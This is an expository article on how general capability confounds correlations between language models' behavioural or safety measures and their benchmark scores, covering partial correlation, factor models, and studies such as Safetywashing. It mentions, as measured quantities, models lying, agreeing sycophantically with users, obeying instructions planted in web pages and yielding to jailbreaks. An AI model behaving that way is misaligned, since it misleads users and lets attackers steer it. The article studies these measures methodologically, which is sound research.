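# Does general capability explain the correlations between language models' behaviour and their benchmark scores?

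## How a shared factor makes two scores correlate, and how it is removed

Researchers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, by giving many of them the same tests. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed test of knowledge or skill. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and GPQA is a smaller set of graduate-level science questions. A behavioural measure records what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies, refuses a harmful request, agrees with a mistaken user or obeys an instruction that a stranger has planted in a web page. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives a simple example of two models with the same benchmark score but different behaviour. Both reach 0.85 accuracy, but one declines to answer 5% of the time and the other 40%.

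Researchers often correlate a behavioural measure with a benchmark score across many language models. But the models also differ in general capability. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others, because its developer trained it on more data, with more computing power or by better methods. Two scores that both rise with general capability will correlate, even if nothing else connects them. Psychologists met this problem a century ago with school marks and intelligence tests, and the tools AI researchers now use to address it, partial correlation and factor models, come largely from that work.

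*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a typical correlation in one of them, R-Judge, where a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether each was unsafe. Across 20 models, those with higher scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge of subjects such as law and chemistry, also tended to judge the records more accurately (a correlation of +0.71).

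Several things could produce that figure. Stronger models may do better at nearly everything, including R-Judge and MMLU. Training that makes a model attentive to danger may also make it a more careful reader, and so raise its MMLU score. Judging a long record of actions may in effect be a test of reading comprehension. Or the way the 20 models were selected may distort the result.

### Correlation across a panel

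A study's panel is the set of models it includes, and n is the number of models in the panel. Many panels include several models from one family, meaning models that share a developer, a base model or a training recipe. Models from the same family are not independent observations, just as siblings are not independent observations in a survey of people's heights.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two scores x and y is

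$$r_{xy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\cdot\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two scores of model i, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the panel averages. The standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$ measure how widely the scores spread, and each is the square root of the average squared distance from the panel average. A model that lies above average on both scores, or below average on both, pushes r up. A model that is high on one and low on the other pushes it down. The result runs from −1 to +1 and expresses how near the models lie to a straight line. When a researcher computes it without adjusting for anything else, it is a raw correlation.

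Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies Pearson's formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. It suits benchmarks because the last few points below a perfect score can be much harder to gain than the same number of points in the middle of the range. The +0.71 for R-Judge is a rank correlation. The two correlations usually agree, but they can differ. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured how far adding a vector to a model's internal activations shifts its behaviour, and correlated this with several geometric properties of the activations. For one property, in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the Pearson correlation was +0.21 and the rank correlation was −0.08.

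A negative correlation can also mean that two measures agree. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.700 between its own measure of capability and models' places on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference. This is fairly good agreement, because better models have lower place numbers, starting at one for the best.

### A correlation of 0.56 with no link behind it

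The general capability factor is the unobserved quantity that would explain why a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on most others. Studies use a capability proxy in its place, which may be a single benchmark, a composite of several, the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. The arithmetic that follows assumes a perfect proxy. Real proxies contain error, so adjusting for them removes too little of the factor's effect.

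Take a behavioural measure X and a benchmark score B that have nothing in common except that both depend on capability C. Put all three in standard units, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models:

$$B = 0.8\,C + e_B, \qquad X = 0.7\,C + e_X$$

The e terms represent everything else that affects each score, and are assumed to be unrelated to capability and to each other. The numbers 0.8 and 0.7 are then the correlations of the two scores with capability. A model one standard deviation above the mean in capability scores, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the benchmark and 0.7 above it on the behaviour.

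The correlation between B and X is the average, over models, of the product of their two expressions. The terms containing an e average to zero, which leaves 0.8 × 0.7 times the average of C². That average is 1 because C is in standard units, so the correlation is 0.56.

In a panel of 30 models, a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.001. The correlation is real, but it comes from C, and a significance test can't detect that because it only tests whether the correlation is zero. C is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

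### Partial correlation

The partial correlation between X and B is what is left after removing the part of each that C predicts. With a single control variable it follows from the three pairwise correlations:

$$r_{XB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{XB} - r_{XC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

The numerator is the raw correlation minus the correlation that the shared factor would produce alone. In the example that is 0.56 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0, as it should be. The denominator rescales the difference because each score varies less once capability is removed. Capability accounts for 64% of the variance of B and 49% of the variance of X, leaving 36% and 51%.

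Because a partial correlation must lie between −1 and +1, the formula also limits the raw correlation. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with capability, the raw correlation between B and X must lie between 0.13 and 0.99. It would be positive even if, among equally capable models, the behaviour went with lower benchmark scores as strongly as possible. When two scores both depend this heavily on capability, a positive raw correlation between them is therefore no evidence of a specific link.

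The same number can be calculated in a way that is easier to picture. A regression of the benchmark score on capability finds the straight line that best predicts the score, and each model's residual is its actual score minus the predicted one. A second regression does the same for the behavioural measure, and the two sets of residuals are then correlated. For example, a model one standard deviation above average in capability has a predicted benchmark score of 0.8. If it scores 1.1, its residual is +0.3. If its behavioural score is 0.5 and the line predicts 0.7, that residual is −0.2. Because the residuals have opposite signs, the model counts as evidence against a positive link, even though it is above average on both scores. With several controls, each regression includes all of them at once.

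For the rank version, Bhattarai and Alhanai convert the variables to ranks before running the same regressions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, explain that ranking first handles a score that rises steadily with capability but not in a straight line. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, handled curvature by fitting a curve instead, and found that this changed little compared with a straight line. They fine-tuned language models on one dataset of sentence pairs and tracked their accuracy on seven others through training. Because accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset affects accuracy on all the others, they regressed it out. They found no clear pattern in the correlations that remained, and two test sets could correlate positively in one model and negatively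 in another.

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how much of a correlation an adjustment for general ability can remove. It compares 45 models that read images as well as text on 13 tasks, which make 78 pairs. The average correlation between paired tasks is +0.66 before the adjustment and +0.09 after it. If the tasks shared only one factor and every pair correlated at 0.66, about 0.08 would still remain, because the adjustment estimates the factor from the average of the other eleven tasks, which is slightly noisy. The links that general ability doesn't explain are in seven pairs of closely related tasks, which kept an average correlation of +0.38, compared with +0.07 for the other 71.

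General ability there means a model's average over the remaining tasks. The two tasks being compared must be left out, because including them can make unrelated scores look negatively correlated. If five unrelated scores are each adjusted for the average of all five, the formula gives a correlation of −0.25 for every pair, because among models with the same average, one that is high on the first score has to be lower on another.

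The size of a partial correlation also depends on how finely the researcher defines capability. *SkillEval* (2026) estimates how well language models have mastered each of a list of skills, and checks the estimates against accuracy on held-out questions for the same skill. With overall accuracy as the control, the average partial correlation over 41 skills is 0.35. A placebo that assigns held-out questions to skills at random within each benchmark still gives 0.22, so much of the 0.35 is not evidence of specific skills. With accuracy on each of five benchmarks as controls, the partial correlation is 0.135 and the placebo is −0.02, so some skill-specific correlation remains. With accuracy on 38 subtasks as controls, the partial correlation drops to 0.021, but subtasks and skills overlap so heavily that these controls also remove most of the skill-specific variation being studied. A partial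 correlation near zero can therefore mean either that the control removed the shared factor or that it was nearly a copy of one of the scores.

### How the same factor can hide a link

Adjusting for capability does not always shrink a correlation. Suppose that stronger models ask users to clarify their questions less often, and that this behaviour correlates −0.6 with capability. The benchmark correlates 0.8 with capability, as before, and the raw correlation between the behaviour and the benchmark is −0.30. A reader who saw only the raw correlation would conclude that asking for clarification is associated with poor performance.

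Capability alone would have produced −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48, and the observed figure is less negative than that:

$$\frac{-0.30-(-0.48)}{\sqrt{(1-0.36)(1-0.64)}} = \frac{0.18}{0.48} = +0.375$$

Among models of equal capability, those that ask more score higher. Given how asking and score each correlate with capability, the raw correlation between them can only lie between −0.96 and 0, so it could not be positive however strong the link between behaviour and benchmark. Statisticians use the term suppression when a shared factor hides a link in this way.

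Tieman and Markou's data contain a real example, in which a variable other than capability hides the link. They examined which of the 703 pairs among 38 models tend to choose the same wrong answers. One candidate predictor was semantic distance, which is how much two models' free-form answers differ in meaning. After adjustment for capability, its association with shared wrong answers was −0.019, with an interval that included zero. They then also adjusted for a second measure of difference, based on how well a compression program can exploit patterns common to the two models' texts, and the association rose to +0.160, with an interval from 0.074 to 0.246. Taken literally, this would mean that models whose answers differ more in meaning choose the same wrong answers more often. But the two measures of difference correlate at 0.789, and only about 37% of the variance in semantic rank is left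 after the second adjustment. Tieman and Markou therefore interpret the +0.160 as describing that remainder, not semantic distance itself. The same caution applies when adjusting for capability, because what is left of a behavioural measure after a heavy adjustment may no longer measure the same behaviour.

### Principal components and factor models

A single benchmark is a narrow proxy for general capability because its scores also reflect its subject matter and quirks. Researchers therefore often combine many benchmarks, using one of two methods that produce similar-looking output but rest on different ideas.

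Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, usually in standard units. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variation could be increased just by using larger weights. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as benchmarks. When all the benchmarks correlate positively, the first component gives each a positive weight and orders the models roughly from weak to strong. PCA re-expresses the table without assuming a cause for the correlations.

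A factor model is a claim about where the correlations come from. With one factor F it states that each benchmark score is

$$B_j = \lambda_j F + e_j$$

where $\lambda_j$, the loading, is the correlation of benchmark j with the factor, and the e terms are independent of F and of each other. Two benchmarks then correlate at the product of their loadings. This is the calculation that gave 0.56, run in reverse, from observed correlations to an unobserved factor. Suppose that three benchmarks correlate at 0.56, 0.72 and 0.63. The only positive loadings that reproduce all three numbers are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Three benchmarks always give just enough equations, so they cannot put the model to a test. A fourth can: with one factor, the correlation of benchmarks 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 has to equal the correlation of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4. When such products disagree by more than chance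 allows, one factor is too few.

Suppose five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.64. The factor model gives each a loading of 0.8, so the factor accounts for 64% of the variance. The first principal component accounts for 71%, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. This gap narrows as the number of benchmarks grows. The methods differ more when the benchmarks are unrelated, because PCA still produces a first component with at least 20% of the variance, and chance correlations raise that share when the panel of models is small. Researchers therefore need a rule for which components to keep. One such rule, Horn's parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component of random data of the same size. *Safety, or Just Capability?* applied this rule to five variables measured on 18 models and kept no components.

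The error term in a factor model combines measurement error with skill that only one benchmark tests. Reliability is the share of a score's variation that is not measurement error. A benchmark with a loading of 0.8 has a reliability of at least 64%, and possibly well above that if it tests something the others do not.

Either method gives every model a number that can serve as C in the partial correlation, provided the researcher leaves the behavioural measure out of the combination. This doesn't establish what the number measures. *The Price of Intelligence* found that its capability scale correlated at 0.930 with Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, across 504 models, but noted that almost any competent measure would pass this check. The scale also correlated at 0.880 with release date, so other things developers changed over the same years, such as safety training or answer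 style, will tend to correlate with capability too.

### Four causal arrangements

So far we have assumed that capability drives both scores. Other causal relationships can produce the same correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.56, and in some of them the adjusted correlation doesn't measure what we want to know.

Capability can be a confounder. Stronger models know more chemistry. Suppose they are also better at telling their user's instructions from text hidden in a web page, so they obey planted instructions less often. Chemistry scores will then correlate with resistance to planted instructions. A researcher who wants to know whether the two are linked apart from overall strength should adjust for capability. The partial correlation of 0 is the right answer, because knowing chemistry does not help a model resist planted instructions in this example.

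Now suppose that some developers train their models to check their work before they answer, and that this habit makes the models better at almost everything. Capability is then a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. The habit correlates 0.7 with capability because it raises capability, and capability correlates 0.8 with the benchmark because it raises the score. The raw correlation is again 0.56 and the partial correlation again 0. Here the full 0.56 is the effect of checking on benchmark scores, and controlling for capability removes it. For this reason, *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, an introduction to causal diagrams for psychologists, lists mediators among the variables that researchers should not control for. The partial correlation of 0 is correct only for the narrower question of whether checking helps on this benchmark in some way other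 than by making the model more capable overall. Statistics alone cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, because mediation and confounding "are identical statistically and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds" (*Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*, 2000).

Capability can also be part of what the behavioural measure tests. Suppose a model's disposition to act safely, T, is unrelated to its capability, C, but the test meant to measure that disposition is hard to understand. The score then mixes the two, say as 0.7 C + 0.71 T, and it correlates 0.7 with capability and 0.56 with the benchmark, even though capability has no effect on the disposition.

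The R-Judge result looks at least partly like this. Its correlation of +0.71 with MMLU is for balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe records that the model flags and the share of harmless records that it clears. The second share, called specificity, correlates only +0.16 with MMLU. With GPQA, the correlations are +0.49 for balanced accuracy and +0.07 for specificity. Most of the link with capability must therefore come from catching the unsafe records, which requires understanding what went wrong in them. Specificity isn't a pure measure of disposition either, since a model that calls every record harmless gets a perfect score on it. Adjusting R-Judge for MMLU would usefully show whether the safety score adds anything to what MMLU already gives, but not whether capable models behave more safely. And if part of acting safely is understanding the situation, the adjustment removes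 part of what the test should measure. A better remedy is a test that scores understanding and disposition separately.

Which models are in the panel may also have depended on their capability. *The Price of Intelligence* observes that labs and leaderboards run frontier models on more benchmarks than older models. Newer tests have scores for especially few models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) started from 548 model configurations. Each of three benchmarks of economically useful work had scores for only 112 to 121 of them, while each academic benchmark had scores for 400 or more.

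If models are selected for the panel on capability alone, the selection distorts only the raw correlation. Suppose the two equations for B and X stay the same and only the spread of capability in the panel changes. If the panel holds only frontier models, and the standard deviation of capability is half the original, the raw correlation drops from 0.56 to 0.24. If the panel runs from very old models to very new ones, and the variance is twice the original, the raw correlation rises to 0.72. Raw correlations from panels with different ranges of capability are therefore not comparable. The partial correlation is 0 in all three cases, so adjusting for capability works here.

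Selecting a sample can create a correlation between two scores when both influence which cases are included. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, explain this with two independent coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. Among the tosses after which the bell rang, a tail on one coin always comes with a head on the other, and if the coins are fair their correlation is −0.5. The bell is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Munafò and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a British study of children and their mothers. In the full cohort, a genetic score for smoking had no association with the mother's education (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means none). In a subset chosen because DNA samples were available, the odds ratio was 1.20, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.41.

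Suppose a leaderboard lists only models with a high overall rating, and the rating rewards both knowledge and careful behaviour. Less knowledgeable models will then make the list only if they are careful, so the two traits will correlate negatively among listed models even if they don't across all the models developers produce. Adjusting for the overall rating makes this worse, because comparing models with equal ratings also selects on a common effect of the two traits. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns about this kind of case, where a badly chosen control can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all.

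Ordinary data cleaning can also select in this way. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which relates the capability of 29 models to the quality of their forecasts, includes a model in a comparison only if at least 80% of its forecasts there could be scored. The rule is reasonable and applied uniformly, but the models that fail it may well be weak, bad forecasters, or both. One of the paper's plots also leaves out five models with enormous errors on measles cases, to keep the same models across panels. A separate plot restores them, so readers can judge how much the exclusion matters.

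The correlation table alone is not enough to tell these arrangements apart. Checking for selection requires the list of models that were tried and dropped. Checking whether a measure partly tests capability requires the scoring rule, the test questions, and a check of whether models that fail understood the task. Separating a confounder from a mediator requires an experiment in which researchers train the behaviour into some copies of a model but not others, then run the benchmark on both groups. If the two groups score the same, the behaviour did not raise the scores.

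## How strong the general factor is among language models

Adjusting for capability with one number makes sense only if one number describes most of the differences between models. Several groups have checked this by running PCA or a factor model on tables of benchmark scores. Most of them find one dominant dimension, but their estimates of how much variance it explains range from about 50% to 92%.

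### The first estimates, 2023 and 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, argued against a single dimension of capability. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, and settled on three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). The three factors explain 82% of the variance. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a text predictor to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (+0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50).

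Twenty-one of the 29 models came from three developers, and the factor model fitted the data poorly. A Bayesian version, which works better with small samples, gave much the same three factors. Researchers also use two of the tests to measure behaviour: TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and BBQ, which measures social bias. Both depended almost entirely on the reasoning factor, with loadings of about 1. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model may have to reason to answer these tests correctly, because its stored knowledge can be misleading.

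A much larger sample gave clearer evidence of a general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Across 12 tests, the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. One factor alone did not reproduce the correlations well, so they fitted a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also load on a narrower factor uncorrelated with it. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

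Ilić and Gignac also measured the correlation between this factor and parameter count, a common proxy for capability. It was 0.54 across 577 models, so size predicts about 29% of the variance in the general factor. A study that adjusts for size alone may fail to remove most of the effect of capability.

Training compute is a better proxy for general capability, at least within a model family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, ran PCA on eight benchmarks and 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, so compute is a weaker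 proxy when a sample includes several families.

### Newer tables

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

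Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, used a more varied set of tests, including some in which models play games or operate a computer. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures a lower share of the variance, about half, and its weights are all positive. A second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It contrasts tests of agents, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a long task, with tests of vision and advanced maths. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

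Epoch AI later looked at this pattern again with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes a single dimension from the start. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the predicted score of model m on benchmark b:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To calculate a maths index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates $C_m$ again from maths benchmarks alone. If a single number described each model perfectly, its maths index would match its general one. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude are above their general index on software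 engineering and below it on maths. The maths gap may be closing, since the two indices were within one point of each other for two recent models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks also suggest a strong common factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

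In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested how many factors are needed to predict models' unpublished benchmark scores. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Using two factors gave the smallest errors. From a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.93 percentage points.

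*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest shares of variance explained by the first component. Of its 39 models, only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, and among those the first component explains 90% of the variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor model | 82% (three factors) |
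| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | PCA | Nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor model | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | PCA | About 50% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Complete parts of an 84-model table | Complete parts of a 133-benchmark table | Matrix decomposition similar to PCA | Over 90% (two factors) |
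| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |

### Why the shares differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first principal component explains a share of the variance equal to (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. If the correlations vary around an average of r, the share is at least that large. The twelve tests in Ilić and Gignac's study have an average correlation of 0.73, so PCA on the same table would give at least 75%, roughly ten percentage points more than their bifactor model, which assigns some of the shared variance to the narrower knowledge and reading factor. PCA also picks up error, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out.

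The same formula shows that Burnell and colleagues' three factors are compatible with a dominant dimension. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so a first principal component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. Their method divides shared variance among several correlated factors, and the same scores can be described as one dominant dimension or as several correlated abilities. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows its skills to correlate, and selects four.

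The choice of tests also affects how strong the general factor appears. Ilić and Gignac took nine of their twelve tests from MMLU, and they acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. Epoch AI's tests cover more kinds of task, so a single dimension could leave more of the variation unexplained. An analysis also can't detect an ability that none of its benchmarks test, or one on which its models hardly differ. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point about benchmark suites in general.

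Including both old and new models also makes the general factor look stronger. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with scores from models many years apart will tend to show high correlations, because such models rank in the same order on almost any test. Its example is METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete and has scores from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Krakauer measured the effect in his own data by removing the straight-line trend of each benchmark score over time, and the first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%. So most of the general factor remains among models of the same age.

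Researchers also have to deal with missing scores. Krakauer left out models with gaps, which halved his sample. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This can raise the first component's share of the variance, because the filled-in scores follow the pattern of the existing ones, but poorly matched models add noise, which lowers the share. These choices may help explain why the first component accounts for only about half of the variance in Epoch AI's PCA, when an average correlation of about 0.73 across 15 benchmarks would imply about 75%. The PCA used only benchmarks from 2023 on and filled in missing scores, while the correlations came from benchmarks that all had at least five models in common. The two results alone don't show how much each difference contributes.

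### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024. He grouped the models by release date and ran PCA on each group's scores on four benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic, competition maths and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through many steps before they answer, arrived in this last period. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise.

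The 64% is very weak evidence for this. Four models can reveal at most three dimensions, and with so few models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm a second factor. No second component passed parallel analysis in the periods he could test.

The drop from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but it could come from a narrower range of capability. Suppose that four benchmarks all correlate at 0.90, so the first component explains about 92% of the variance. If the standard deviation of capability then halves and nothing else changes, the correlation drops to 0.69 and the first component's share to 77%, without any specialisation. The earlier period did cover a wide range of capability, including Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58 on Krakauer's general scale from 0 to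 100. Correlations would also be weaker on benchmarks where most models score close to the maximum. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, instead of dividing them into periods, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

He also reports that after he removes the first component from the five-benchmark table, the ten remaining correlations average −0.24 and seven of them are negative. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs between skills. But the first component is close to an average of all five benchmarks, and removing such an average makes even unrelated scores correlate negatively, at −0.25 in the earlier example. The evidence for specialisation is how far individual pairs depart from that figure. Competition maths and GPQA still correlate at +0.59, while school arithmetic and GPQA correlate at −0.80.

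If the general factor has weakened, a single benchmark has become a worse control for capability. In the earlier example, a behaviour and a benchmark correlate at 0.56 only because both depend on capability. If a researcher can't observe capability and adjusts for another benchmark instead, a partial correlation remains, due entirely to the capability differences that the adjustment missed. It is 0.09 if the second benchmark shares 92% of its variance with the general factor, 0.32 if it shares 64%, and 0.39 if it shares half.

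Controlling for the average of ten benchmarks that each share 64% of their variance with the factor would leave a partial correlation of only 0.06. This is a good reason to use a composite, such as the capabilities score that Ren and colleagues built for their study of safety benchmarks.

A composite doesn't account for a second dimension of ability. Suppose a benchmark has loadings of 0.8 on general capability and 0.5 on skill at long computer tasks, a behaviour has loadings of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two abilities are uncorrelated. The raw correlation between the behaviour and the benchmark is 0.60. Even a perfect adjustment for general capability leaves a correlation of 0.38, because both scores still reflect skill at computer tasks. A researcher could mistake this for a link specific to the behaviour. Some studies therefore use factor models with separate dimensions for safety and reasoning.

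### One ability or many

Even a very strong general factor is compatible with different explanations of why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of that work at once.

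Benchmark scores would correlate in much the same way whether models had one general ability or many separate abilities that all rose with their developer's overall effort. For example, a model's level on each of ten separate abilities might be the sum of its developer's effort and an independent amount for that ability. If effort has three times the variance of each independent amount, any two abilities will correlate at 0.75, and the first principal component will explain about 78% of the variance. A single underlying ability with a loading of 0.87 on each of ten tests would give exactly the same figures. PCA and factor models use only the correlations, so they can't tell the two cases apart.

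Psychologists have argued over the same problem since Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one general intelligence explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that many small abilities could produce the same correlations if different tests drew on overlapping sets of them. Krakauer points out that developers train language models on much of the same text, design each one to improve on earlier models, and optimise them for well-known benchmarks. Each of these practices could also produce positive correlations without a shared ability.

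Epoch AI sees the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and agent tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI thinks developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of this data if improvements carried over freely from one task to another. But training on it may also improve other abilities.

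A more direct test would find an unusual task that developers didn't train for, and check whether scores on it still follow the general factor. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. And benchmarks on which the best models do badly may attract more attention, which would bias the choice of tests.

In a small test of this kind, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. The models' scores had almost no correlation (+0.09) with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to +0.68, so the result is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. A single score combining the study's three kinds of psychological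 test correlated with the benchmark average at 0.86.

In the deep world, adjusting for capability removes differences in underlying ability, while in the contingent world it removes differences in how much work developers put in overall, which may include safety training. In the contingent world, a developer with more money and staff could produce a model that scores higher on benchmarks and also refuses harmful requests more reliably, even if neither result depends on the other. The general factor would predict refusals in a panel of such models, but making a model better at maths or programming would not make it refuse more often.

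## Safety benchmarks compared with a capabilities score

If one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models on ordinary benchmarks, it may also account for much of what safety benchmarks measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, using benchmarks for ethics, truthfulness, bias, resistance to attack and several other properties. Scores on around half of the benchmarks had a strong positive correlation with general capability. A developer could therefore raise a model's "truthfulness" score by training a larger model and present the increase as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

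Their results describe openly available models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o, which they scored separately, was already well ahead of all of them.

### Building the score

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which have had instruction tuning, and 27 base models, which have not, on twelve capability benchmarks. These included MMLU, school arithmetic, competition maths, medical exam questions and several tests of common sense. They standardised the scores on each benchmark and ran PCA on each group's results. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models. The figure for chat models is close to the 70.2% expected if all twelve benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675, their average correlation.

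A model's capabilities score is its value on the first component. Among chat models, the scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, for example by counting failed attacks instead of successful ones. They then computed each benchmark's rank correlation with the capabilities score. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to look safer on that benchmark.

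The paper also correlated safety benchmark scores with estimated training compute for the 21 chat models that had an estimate. Most correlations were similar to those with the capabilities score. For the ETHICS benchmark, the correlation was 0.816 with compute and 0.822 with the capabilities score. This adds little independent evidence, because compute and the capabilities score rank models almost identically (their rank correlation is 0.965 for base models).

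Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, and an average correlation of 0.675 between their own capability benchmarks. The 0.675 figure is too low a standard for a correlation with the capabilities score, because that score combines twelve benchmarks and so contains less noise than any one of them. A thirteenth benchmark that correlated at 0.675 with each of the twelve would correlate at about 0.81 with their average. ETHICS correlates with the capabilities score as strongly as another capability test would, while Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) has a clearly weaker correlation of 0.621.

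The 0.40 cutoff is also rough. With 26 models, eight of them from the Qwen family, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. The cutoff applies only to positive correlations, so a benchmark with a correlation of −0.67 counts as low. That makes sense if the worry is that developers can raise a safety score just by building stronger models, but it doesn't mean that the benchmark is independent of capability.

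### Which benchmarks rise with capability

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.822 | +0.703 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Picks the true answer over a popular falsehood | +0.812 | +0.697 |
| MT-Bench | Gives better answers in conversation, as rated by a language model | +0.787 | +0.642 |
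| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.483 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's own opinion less often | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resists more attacks | −0.314 | −0.792 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model (TAP) | Resists more attacks | −0.428 | −0.787 |
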